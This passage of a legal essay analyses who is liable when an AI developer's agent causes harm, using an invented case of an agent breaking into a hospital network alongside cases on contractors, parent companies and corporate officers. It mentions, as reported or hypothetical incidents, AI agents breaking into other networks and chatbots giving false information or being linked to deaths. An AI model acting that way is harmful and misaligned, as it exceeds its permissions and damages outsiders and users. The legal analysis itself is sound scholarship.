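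The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 to justifying the duty by ability to pay, because contractors are often richer than the people who hire them. Lady Hale replied in *Woodland* that large organisations now outsource to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Her reply fits frontier AI, since SB 53's main duties cover only developers with large revenues, while a small testing firm might go bankrupt over the hospital's claim. But wealth cannot justify the duty by itself, or the richest company near an accident would always pay. It is only a reason to choose between parties who already have some connection to the harm.

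### Why courts keep the category small

Lord Sumption said the main problem was how to "prevent the exception from eating up the rule". If danger alone made a duty non-delegable, a great many businesses would have to answer for every contractor. He also thought such a rule unnecessary, because ordinary negligence law already demands more care as the risk rises. His reasoning is a real obstacle to the argument that frontier AI developers must owe non-delegable duties because their technology is so dangerous. An English court would look for some further connection between the developer and the victim.

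Judges also worry about the cost of non-delegable duties. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Tomlinson feared a "chilling effect" on schools that offer activities they cannot provide themselves, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment Woodland*. Lord Sumption answered that until recently schools had used their own staff for most of this work and were liable for them anyway. Similarly, an AI developer is already liable for the carelessness of employees who test its systems, so a non-delegable duty would only remove the legal advantage of outsourcing that work.

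A school is not liable for a contractor's carelessness when its own duty is only to arrange the service. An earlier court rejected a claim over a careless taxi firm because the education authority only had to arrange and pay for the children's transport. Similarly, if an AI statute requires a developer to obtain an outside assessment, a developer that hires a competent assessor may have met its duty even if the assessor does the work badly. That argument would be weaker if the statute required the developer to ensure adequate testing.

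### When the AI is the supposed delegate

A company might also try to treat the agent as the contractor. Air Canada came close to this when its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that a bereavement discount was available after the flight. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), which analyses a bill designed to rule the argument out. Dickinson Wright notes that in the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

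California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Defendants keep other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or organisations. Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and it was amended late to clarify what defendants could still present (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025).

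A developer cannot defend itself by saying "the agent decided to do it", but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do such a thing. That argument could bring back much of the old defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) recognised that AI systems can behave in ways their developers do not foresee. A developer might also argue that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular design choice, as the National Law Review notes. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 weakened these arguments, and a developer will now find it hard to claim that nobody could have imagined an agent breaking into someone else's network.

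AB 316 therefore changes less than it may seem to. It does not create strict liability or a non-delegable duty, and the victim still has to prove every part of the claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the bill abolished, so the bill mostly saves victims the cost of fighting that defence. In a recent lawsuit against OpenAI, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued that the company could not escape liability by claiming that "an AI did it". According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI's response was about its own conduct, such as slowing development and holding back a model. The suit relies on a computer-crime statute, and such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. A Senate bill announced in October 2026, the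 AI Agent Accountability Act, would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that human liability will not be enough, because AI agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. It proposes giving AI systems a legal identity through "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run, which could hold property and pay damages. An AI that needs money and computing power to reach its goals would then have a reason to obey the law. The human owners could still be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The proposal might improve the behaviour of agents, but it would also create the kind of separately responsible entity that Air Canada claimed its chatbot was. A developer could shift blame to an A-corp with almost no assets. To protect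 victims, either the developer would need to keep a non-delegable duty or the A-corp would need to carry enough insurance.

### The hospital's claim against the company

In the invented case, the company is liable for the chief safety officer's carelessness, including the failure to pass on the memo, because the officer is an employee. The testers are contractors. If they did competent work on the version they received, the company has no negligence of theirs to answer for under a non-delegable duty. The hospital should then argue that the company itself was careless to release a version with untested internet tools. If the testers were negligent, the hospital would have to persuade a court that releasing such an agent falls into one of the dangerous categories. In California the company cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, and the memo makes it hard to argue that nobody foresaw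 a break-in. Whether the parent company is also liable for its subsidiary depends on separate rules of company law. The duty belongs to the company, so the hospital would need a separate legal ground to make the chief executive pay personally.

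## Subsidiaries and parent companies

In the invented case, a wholly owned subsidiary runs the agent, so the parent company will tell the hospital to sue the subsidiary. If the subsidiary has $5 million, that defence saves the parent $195 million. It rests on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts. A parent company is a shareholder, so it normally does not pay for its subsidiary's wrongs.

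### When courts disregard the company

Lawyers call the separation between a company and its owners the corporate veil. A court pierces the veil when it makes the owners pay what the company owes. US courts generally do this only when the owners have misused the company for a wrongful purpose, most notably fraud, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). English courts are also reluctant to do it without fraud or serious wrongdoing, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Spotlight on parent companies and environmental management*.

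Owning every share and choosing the directors is not misuse. Neither is setting up a subsidiary to keep a risky business separate from the rest of the group, which is one of the main reasons for having subsidiaries. The hospital would need evidence of something worse, such as the parent emptying the subsidiary's bank account after hearing of the break-in. Some US courts also consider whether the owners ever gave the company enough money to cover its risks, but usually as one factor among several.

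The hospital's better argument is that the parent was itself careless and should pay for its own wrong. This argument doesn't require the court to pierce the corporate veil, and the dispute is then about what the parent did.

### Who ran the chemical plant?

*Bestfoods* concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that had polluted the soil and groundwater for years. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, created a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the business, and the pollution continued. CPC sold the plant in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt in 1977. State officials then found thousands of leaking drums of waste, some exploding. By the time the federal government sued over the cleanup, which would cost tens of millions of dollars, CPC's old subsidiary no longer existed.

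The pollution statute makes anyone who "operated" a site liable for cleaning it up. The trial judge held CPC liable largely because it had picked the subsidiary's directors and put its own executives in the top jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning because liability under the statute depended on whether CPC ran the plant, not on whether it ran the subsidiary.

The difference matters because executives often work for both companies. Courts presume that these executives "change hats" and act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The presumption weakens as their conduct departs from normal business practice, and is weakest when they do something that plainly hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent.

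Under *Bestfoods*, a parent can monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. It becomes one when its people manage the dangerous activity in a way that goes beyond normal oversight. In that case, G.R.D. Williams was director of governmental and environmental affairs at the parent, CPC. He had no job at the subsidiary, so he could not have been acting as one of its officers, yet he issued directives on how it should answer regulators. The justices thought this was enough for the case against CPC to continue, and left the lower court to decide how much he had done.

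*Bestfoods* interprets one pollution statute, and a court hearing a negligence claim over an AI agent would not have to apply its definition of an operator. But the justices drew on ordinary company law for the idea that a parent answers for its own acts. For an AI agent, the equivalent of running the plant would be setting its permissions, watching its logs or deciding when to switch it off, but not approving the subsidiary's annual budget. The justices also approve a hypothetical in which a parent keeps the two companies scrupulously separate and funds the subsidiary properly, but supervises its hazardous waste every day. A court would not pierce the veil in that case, but the parent would still be liable for its own part in handling the waste.

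### Group policies after Vedanta

English courts are more willing to hold a company liable because of its oversight. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian citizens sued a British mining company and its Zambian subsidiary over toxic emissions from the Nchanga copper mine. The UK Supreme Court had to decide only whether the claim could go ahead in England, so the claimants just had to show that there was a real issue to be tried, which Freshfields' *Lungowe v Vedanta* notes is a low bar. The case settled in 2021, according to Ashurst's *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta*, and no court found Vedanta liable.

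The judgment's influence comes from Lord Briggs's account of when a parent owes a duty to people whom its subsidiary harms. Owning a subsidiary gives the parent an opportunity to control what it does, and the duty depends on how far the parent takes that opportunity. He declined to create a special test for parent companies. A commentary on the case, *Vedanta Resources Plc v Lungowe*, identifies three ways in which a group-wide policy could produce a duty:

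- The policy itself is defective, and the subsidiary causes harm by following it.
- The parent takes active steps to see that the subsidiary follows the policy. Lord Briggs mentioned "training, supervision and enforcement", in a passage that Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) quotes.
- The parent publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries to that degree, even if it does not.

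In the last situation, a parent company can be at fault for doing nothing. Lord Briggs thought its inaction might amount to abandoning a responsibility that it had publicly taken on, as RPC's *Duty of care can exist between parent company and third parties* explains. The claimants relied heavily on a sustainability report in which Vedanta described its group-wide environmental standards, the related training and its compliance checks.

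A frontier developer's published safety framework is a similar document, and usually a more detailed one. A parent that publishes a framework and lets its subsidiary ignore it could be accused of abandoning its responsibility. If the subsidiary follows a framework that allows testing without the tools the product will have, the hospital can argue that the framework was defective. It would still have to persuade an English court that the parent owed a duty to a stranger whose losses are largely financial, which is harder than establishing a duty to people whose water was poisoned.

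### The Mariana dam

On 5 November 2015 the Fundão Dam in south-east Brazil collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste. The collapse killed 19 people, destroyed a village and polluted the Doce River to the Atlantic, more than 600 km away. Samarco, a Brazilian company, owned and operated the dam. The mining group BHP owned half of Samarco through a local subsidiary, and the Brazilian company Vale owned the other half. More than 600,000 people and organisations sued BHP's British and Australian parent companies in England.

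In November 2025 Mrs Justice O'Farrell held BHP liable in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd* (2025). She applied Brazilian law, which makes a "polluter" strictly liable, a term that includes anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the polluting activity. BHP argued that Samarco held the licence and ran the dam, and that BHP had merely used its powers as a shareholder. She found that BHP had gone much further, with representatives on Samarco's committees and its Brazilian iron ore team involved in everything from strategy to operational detail. According to the law firm Bracewell (2025), it also counted that BHP had taken responsibility for assessing and managing Samarco's risks, including through audits, and that it had invested heavily and profited.

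She also found BHP at fault. According to passages quoted in the Law Gazette, there had been obvious warning signs, including seepage and cracking, and it was "imprudent to continue to raise the dam" without a proper written stability analysis. But she rejected a second strict liability claim, based on Brazil's Civil Code, and sided with BHP on some questions about settlements that victims had already signed. She also rejected the argument that BHP was liable under Brazilian company law for abusing its power as a controlling shareholder, so BHP was liable for its part in the dam and had no separate liability as a shareholder.

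In January 2026, in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, O'Farrell ordered BHP to pay 90% of the claimants' costs of the liability trial and refused permission to appeal on liability. The Court of Appeal also refused permission in May. Fraser (2026) accused BHP of "island-hopping", meaning that it picked out isolated documents although the judge had weighed all the evidence. A trial on the remaining issues, including how much BHP must pay, is due to run from the second half of 2027 into 2028.

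The judgment's relevance outside Brazil is debatable. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* stresses that it applies Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. The barristers at Brick Court Chambers think its findings on control, responsibility for risk and participation indicate how an English court might decide a case like *Vedanta*. Both are right, but the finding of strict liability is less helpful in an English negligence claim, where the claimants would have to prove carelessness.

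| What the parent does | *Bestfoods* (US pollution statute) | *Vedanta* (negligence) | BHP (Brazilian law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the subsidiary | Not enough | Not enough | Relevant, together with control and other factors |
| Monitors it and sets general policies | Not enough | May be enough if the policy is defective or the parent enforces it | Audits and risk management counted against BHP |
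| Directs the dangerous work through its own staff | Enough, if it goes beyond normal oversight | Strong evidence of a duty | Counted against BHP |

The litigation also shows what it takes to prove a claim against a parent. BHP called seven factual witnesses and the claimants called none, so the claimants had to rely on experts, cross-examination and BHP's own documents. Ashurst notes that these included spreadsheets that set deadlines for Samarco on matters such as costs, production and risk. The claimants' lawyers put their costs up to the end of the liability trial at £189 million, which O'Farrell called extraordinarily high. The hospital's claim would be far smaller, but it too would depend on getting the parent's internal messages.

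### Is it safer to look away?

BHP's audits of Samarco helped the claimants, because the judge would have had less evidence of control if BHP had never asked about the dam. This may discourage parent companies from overseeing their subsidiaries, a worry that also followed *Vedanta*. Hughes-Jennett and Hood (2019) raised the possibility that companies would be put off having group policies at all, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Zambian farmers can take Vedanta to court over water pollution* warned of a "chilling effect" on companies' willingness to set policies centrally or report on them. For AI, discouraging central oversight would be perverse, because the parent often employs the people who best understand the model.

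Bracewell responds that the benefits of monitoring and directing a subsidiary will almost certainly outweigh the extra risk of liability, because good supervision makes accidents less likely. Negligence law also protects a careful parent. A parent that takes on supervision must use reasonable care, but if it does, it has not breached its duty, even if something goes wrong. This protection does not apply under strict liability. Under the Brazilian pollution rule, a parent that supervised a dam very well would be more exposed to liability than one that ignored it, and its care would not count in its favor if the dam collapsed.

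A parent company that stays out of its subsidiary's affairs also gives up the reputational benefit of announcing high standards, because under *Vedanta* it could be held liable for failing to carry out supervision it had advertised. Ashurst advises companies to choose deliberately between limiting their intervention and strengthening their oversight, and then to describe their role accurately. This is sensible legal advice, but it still allows companies to limit their intervention, which is worse for the public.

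A company that trains a frontier model can hardly distance itself from safety decisions, because it built the product and SB 53 already holds large developers to their published frameworks. A parent company has a stronger incentive to keep its distance. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can reportedly halt a release, and California has sued the Foundation as well as the company beneath it. If such powers made a nonprofit parent liable for every release it allowed, its lawyers might advise giving them up. *Bestfoods* reduces this risk by protecting ordinary oversight, but a committee that rules on individual models does more than set general policy. A statute could remove the incentive altogether by imposing the duty on the parent whether or not it supervises.

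### Affiliates in AI statutes

AI laws mostly don't go that far. For its revenue threshold, SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it, and the New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI also count affiliates' revenue. This prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by booking its sales through a sister company, but it does not make the sister company liable. The duties still belong to the developer, which in OpenAI's case is a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC. A group could in principle train its models in a company with few assets, and the state would then have trouble collecting a penalty from it.

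The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, uses the same technique at the federal level. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The bill's emergency orders would also bind affiliates, successors (those who take over the developer's business) and assigns (those who take over its rights). The Muskegon plant passed through several owners, and two of the companies that had polluted the site were defunct by the time the government sued. Similarly, an order that bound only the original developer could lose its force once the model moved to a new company.

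However, the bill defines "affiliate" to cover companies that control one another, or are under common control, "through an intermediary". A literal reading would leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the simplest arrangement and the one in the invented case. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

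California came closer to dealing with evasive corporate structures in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill placed its duties on whoever trained the model. Versions of it would also have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the developer had purposely and unreasonably structured the group to avoid liability and that structure hindered the collection of penalties or damages.

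That is a lower standard than fraud, but the clause would not have applied to a developer that set up a properly funded company to sell its agent, since there would have been money to collect. The bill also left enforcement to the attorney general, so the hospital could not have relied on the clause in its own lawsuit.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

A developer can also try to move the loss to its customers. Dickinson Wright describes a provider's terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, and such terms can be effective between the two companies. If a customer's agent damages the customer's own database, the customer may have no claim against the provider. If the customer has also agreed to reimburse the provider (an indemnity), the provider may be able to pass on what it has to pay to others.

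Neither clause binds the hospital, which can still sue the provider, win and collect. The provider can then try to recover the money from its customer, but bears the loss if the customer is bankrupt. An indemnity from a wholly owned subsidiary is worth even less, because unless an insurer backs it, the money only moves within the same group. The law also limits what the parties can agree between themselves. California's Civil Code, for example, does not allow people to contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury.

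Contracts can still affect an outsider's claim indirectly. If the customer chose the agent's permissions and could shut it off, that is evidence that the customer, rather than the provider, was running it. A contract that merely states this is weak evidence if the provider's engineers were adjusting the agent every day. The hospital's position would also change if it were a customer, because the developer would argue that the hospital had accepted the terms. Versions of SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by voiding contracts that shifted liability under the bill to other people in exchange for access to the developer's products.

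### The hospital's claim against the parent

In the invented case, the hospital should sue both companies. Nothing suggests fraud, so the hospital probably cannot pierce the corporate veil, but it does not need to if the parent itself was careless. The parent's chief executive approved the release on the advice of the parent's safety officer, the warning memo went no further than that officer, and staff worked under the parent's framework. If neither executive has a job at the subsidiary, the parent cannot argue that they were acting for the subsidiary. If the chief executive also chairs the subsidiary, the parent can make that argument, though it is weak if the subsidiary's own managers had no real say. The subsidiary would protect the parent mainly from mistakes the subsidiary made alone, such as its engineers giving the agent extra passwords without telling the parent.

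## When the person in charge is personally liable

The hospital could win against both companies without the chief executive paying anything, because officers do not owe their company's debts. To hold the chief executive liable, someone has to prove that the chief executive personally committed a wrong. A civil court can make officers pay for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) if they took part in it. Some US criminal statutes go further and punish officers who had the power to prevent an offence but did not. Many British statutes punish officers if the company committed an offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

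### Taking part in a tort

Working for a company does not excuse anyone from being careful. A lorry driver who carelessly runs somebody over is liable along with the employer, and so is a manager who sent the lorry out knowing its brakes had failed. Cases about executives who failed to prevent harm are harder.

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue the directors of her owners' association personally, as well as the association itself. After a burglary, she had asked for better outdoor lighting at her Los Angeles housing complex and eventually installed her own. The board ordered her to remove it. With her lights off, an intruder attacked and robbed her.

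Under *Frances T.*, directors are liable for torts they authorise, direct or take part in. They can also be liable if they knew or should have known that a hazard under their control could injure someone and carelessly let it continue. The claimant must also show that a prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

The type of loss also matters. The same court observed in 1970 that most cases holding a company's agents personally liable for taking part in its torts involved physical injury rather than financial loss, so an injured patient again has a better claim than the hospital.

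### Suits against AI executives

Claimants have named AI executives in several lawsuits over chatbots, but no court seems to have decided yet whether any executive is personally liable for what a chatbot did. Most rulings so far are about procedure.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of Character Technologies' chatbots, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the founders had personally written and designed much of the underlying model, and had left Google to avoid its safety rules. If true, they would have participated more directly than executives usually do. But the founders did not live in Florida, where she sued, and she conceded that the court had no power over them under the state's ordinary rules. She argued instead that the court should pierce the corporate veil because the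 company was merely the founders' alter ego.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Garcia gather evidence on this point and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days. They did so that August, according to *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (MLex, 2025) reports that they had already raised a similar objection there. Garcia's case settled before any decision on the merits, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Mondaq), so the court never decided whether building the model made the founders liable.

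OpenAI's Sam Altman has less room for that objection in California, where his company is based. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued him over the death of their son Adam, also named ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants in their *First Amended Complaint*. A San Francisco court is handling their suit together with eleven others, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but this does not settle any question about Altman's own conduct. Altman and OpenAI supported the arrangement and Matthew Raine opposed it, according to the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

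The ruling covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) went against Altman and other defendants, but it did not decide whether he was personally liable, as the headline may suggest. The suit was brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the defendants had argued only that a similar case in state court should displace this one. The judge thought the two cases were different enough to continue side by side.

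Some complaints also focus more on Altman's character than on his decisions. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by a Californian who says he nearly died because of ChatGPT, recounts a former colleague's accusation that Altman told different people opposite things. Even if true, the accusation does not prove that he took part in designing a dangerous product. Daily Journal's *Court allows company claims to proceed in OpenAI v Ravine* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed trademark claims against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but let claims against the company continue. According to Courthouse News, the judge wanted specific action by the officer. Trademark law has its own rules, but claimants in the chatbot cases will face a similar demand.

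Florida's allegations come closer to meeting it. The state sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that Altman overruled safety staff, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week to beat a Google launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. If Altman ordered that, he took part in the decision to test less, even if others ran the tests. The allegations are unproven, and Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

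The suits closest to the hospital's, over break-ins by AI agents, have been against companies. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over such incidents, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names no executives. This is unsurprising because the groups want court orders changing how the companies behave, and such orders bind a company whoever runs it. A claimant seeking damages has more reason to also sue an executive, particularly if the company might run out of money.

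### Rats in the warehouse

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which protects an executive who relied on other people. The main American exception comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four.

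The majority reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves against bad drugs, and that a company can act only through people. Congress had therefore put the risk on anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even someone otherwise innocent. The majority declined to list which employees this covered and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. The dissenters thought officers who had done nothing wrong themselves should not be punished unless Congress had clearly said so.

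*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. Acme Markets had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Its president, John Park, worked in Philadelphia and delegated sanitation and other routine operations. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found droppings along the walls and a hole that a rodent had chewed in a bale of jello.

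The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore division's vice-president was investigating and would put things right. Park testified that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Inspectors returned in March and found that conditions had improved, but there was still contaminated food. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five offences under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Acme pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial.

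Park offered the defence that the hypothetical chief executive would. He had put dependable people in charge, had no reason to doubt them, and acted through them once he knew of the problem. His lawyer asked the jurors what else they could do, with hundreds of shops to run, but hire people they trusted. The prosecution answered with the 1970 letter. Apart from the division vice-president, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, so Park already knew that his system had failed once. On cross-examination he agreed that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company".

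The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Park only if he had "a responsible relationship to the issue". Being president was not enough, but he need not have taken part or consciously done wrong. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and he was fined $50 for each. The maximum for each count was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

An appeal court threw out the conviction because the jurors might have thought they could convict without any wrongful action by Park. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the statute requires officers to look for violations and correct them, and above all to set up measures that prevent them. The test has four steps:

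1. The company committed an offence under a statute that the doctrine covers.
2. The officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
3. The officer failed to do so.
4. If the officer produces evidence of having been powerless, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power.

Knowledge is not one of the steps. The fourth step is known as the impossibility defence, because the statute does not require what is "objectively impossible". Burger noted that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses free of elementary sanitary violations. The president of a large company therefore has an excuse for missing small local failures, but a much weaker one for failures in a few important places.

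More than one person can be liable under the test, including people without final authority. Burger wrote that the duty need not fall on just one employee, so the Baltimore vice-president could have been guilty too. Delegating sanitation to him did not remove Park's potential liability.

### Prison for the egg producers

For decades the best-known penalty under *Park* was a modest fine, but in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) the penalty included prison. Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. The company's own tests had been finding salmonella in its barns and hens for years. The company pleaded guilty to bribing a federal inspector and to selling eggs with false dates, and both DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible officers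 to shipping adulterated eggs. The government accepted that it had no evidence they knew these eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

The federal appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Murphy held that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the offence, not for their employees' crimes. Judge Gruender relied more on the trial judge's finding that they had been negligent, and read *Park* as requiring negligence. Judge Beam, dissenting, thought prison was unconstitutional because the prosecution had not proved a guilty mind. In 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

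This leaves unclear whether an executive is guilty if they asked every sensible question, got reassuring answers and still had the power to stop the shipment. They are guilty if *Park* imposes strict liability, but innocent on Gruender's reading because they took reasonable care. The DeCosters' case did not settle the point because there was evidence that the DeCosters had been careless.

### Is it fair to punish someone who did not know?

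The constitutional objection is that convicting people without any fault of their own violates due process, the guarantee of fair legal treatment. The appeal court in Park's case accepted a version of this objection. Burger replied that the test already requires some blame, since the jury must find that the officer had the power to prevent the violation and did not. He added that people choose to take charge of businesses that affect public health, so the public may expect a great deal of them. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability to wilful violations and gross negligence, but a committee of the two houses dropped the change.

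Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed with most of this. He understood the majority to have adopted a negligence standard, which he supported, but the trial judge had not given the jury that standard. The judge told the jurors only to convict Park if he was responsible, and they had to work out for themselves what that meant. Stewart's criticism is persuasive, because a juror could easily have confused the responsibility that any company president has with the kind that deserves punishment.

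Courts have also defended such convictions by pointing to their light penalties and limited effect on a person's reputation. That reasoning fit Park's $250 fine but is harder to accept for the DeCosters' prison sentences. The consequences can also go beyond the sentence. Three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty under the doctrine in 2007 and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. The government then barred them from federal health programmes for years, which made it hard for them to work in their industry. The strongest argument for the doctrine is based on officers' power, and it justifies convicting someone who was not careless better than it justifies imprisoning them.

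### Consent, connivance or neglect

British law more often requires some fault for an officer to be guilty. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a director, manager or similar officer is guilty alongside the company if they consented to or connived in its offence, or if the offence was attributable to their neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The prosecution must first prove that the company committed an offence, then connect the officer to it through consent, connivance or neglect. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned, Lord Hope explained that officers consent if they know the material facts and agree to what is happening. Connivance is closer to knowing and letting it carry on without comment. Neglect can be proved without knowledge, if the officer should have been alert to the danger and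 failed to take steps that were part of the job.

Lord Hope also said that if officers were in daily contact with the work, prosecutors may need little more than the offence itself to prove neglect. If officers worked somewhere else and did not directly control what happened, prosecutors may need detailed evidence of what they did wrong. A chief executive who personally approves each release is therefore easier to convict than one who sees a quarterly summary. But a chief executive who relies on the summary could still be convicted if a competent one would have asked for more.

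Section 37 gives a powerful but careful officer more protection than *Park* does. An American jury can start from the officer's power to prevent the offence, while a British jury must find that the offence was attributable to something the officer did or failed to do.

### Tesco's washing powder

Section 37 applies only if the company is guilty, so it matters how easily a company can be found guilty. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1972), a poster in a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced-price packets ran out, an assistant put out ordinary ones, the store manager failed to check, and a customer had to pay full price. Tesco was charged under a consumer protection law that excused a defendant who had taken all reasonable care if the offence was someone else's fault.

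The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Tesco's conviction. The judges accepted that Tesco had a good system of supervision and that the store manager was "another person", separate from the company. Only people at or near the top, who represent the company's "directing mind", count as the company itself for this purpose. A shopkeeper who personally made the same mistake could not have blamed another person. The decision therefore favoured large companies, where layers of staff separate the board from the people who make mistakes.

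In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized and 193 people died, but the manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because prosecutors could not prove that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty. Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which bases liability on how senior management as a whole ran the activity. The Act punishes only organisations, so it gives prosecutors no new way to prosecute a chief executive.

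Parliament has also moved away from the directing mind test in other areas. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes an organisation guilty of certain economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was written to extend that rule to all offences. *Nattrass* never gave companies much protection under the 1974 safety law. In a 1995 case about British Steel, the Court of Appeal held that a company could not escape its safety duty by showing that its head office had taken reasonable care. Once the company is guilty, prosecutors can use section 37 against its officers.

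### Which laws reach AI executives?

In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine still centres on the food and drug statute. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also let prosecutors charge "any responsible corporate officer", but most of their offences require negligence or knowledge, so the phrase mainly widens the group of people whom prosecutors can charge.

The main AI laws contain nothing similar. California's SB 53 and New York's law on frontier AI impose their penalties on developers, and the EU AI Act has no rule that makes officers liable for a company's fine. The closest British example is probably the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers some chatbots and makes officers liable for offences committed with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Its offences mostly concern matters such as refusing information to the regulator, so they would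 not cover an agent breaking into a hospital.

Tsetis used to run a company that sold hair growth supplements, which are governed by the same statute as in *Park*. He reports that personal legal responsibility kept him awake at night, and he wants AI executives to face it too. But he would punish only leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems. His standard is much more lenient than the one in *Park*, which allows courts to convict a leader who never heard a warning. Krook (2026) proposes strict liability offences for AI developers in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*.

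### The chief executive and the missing memo

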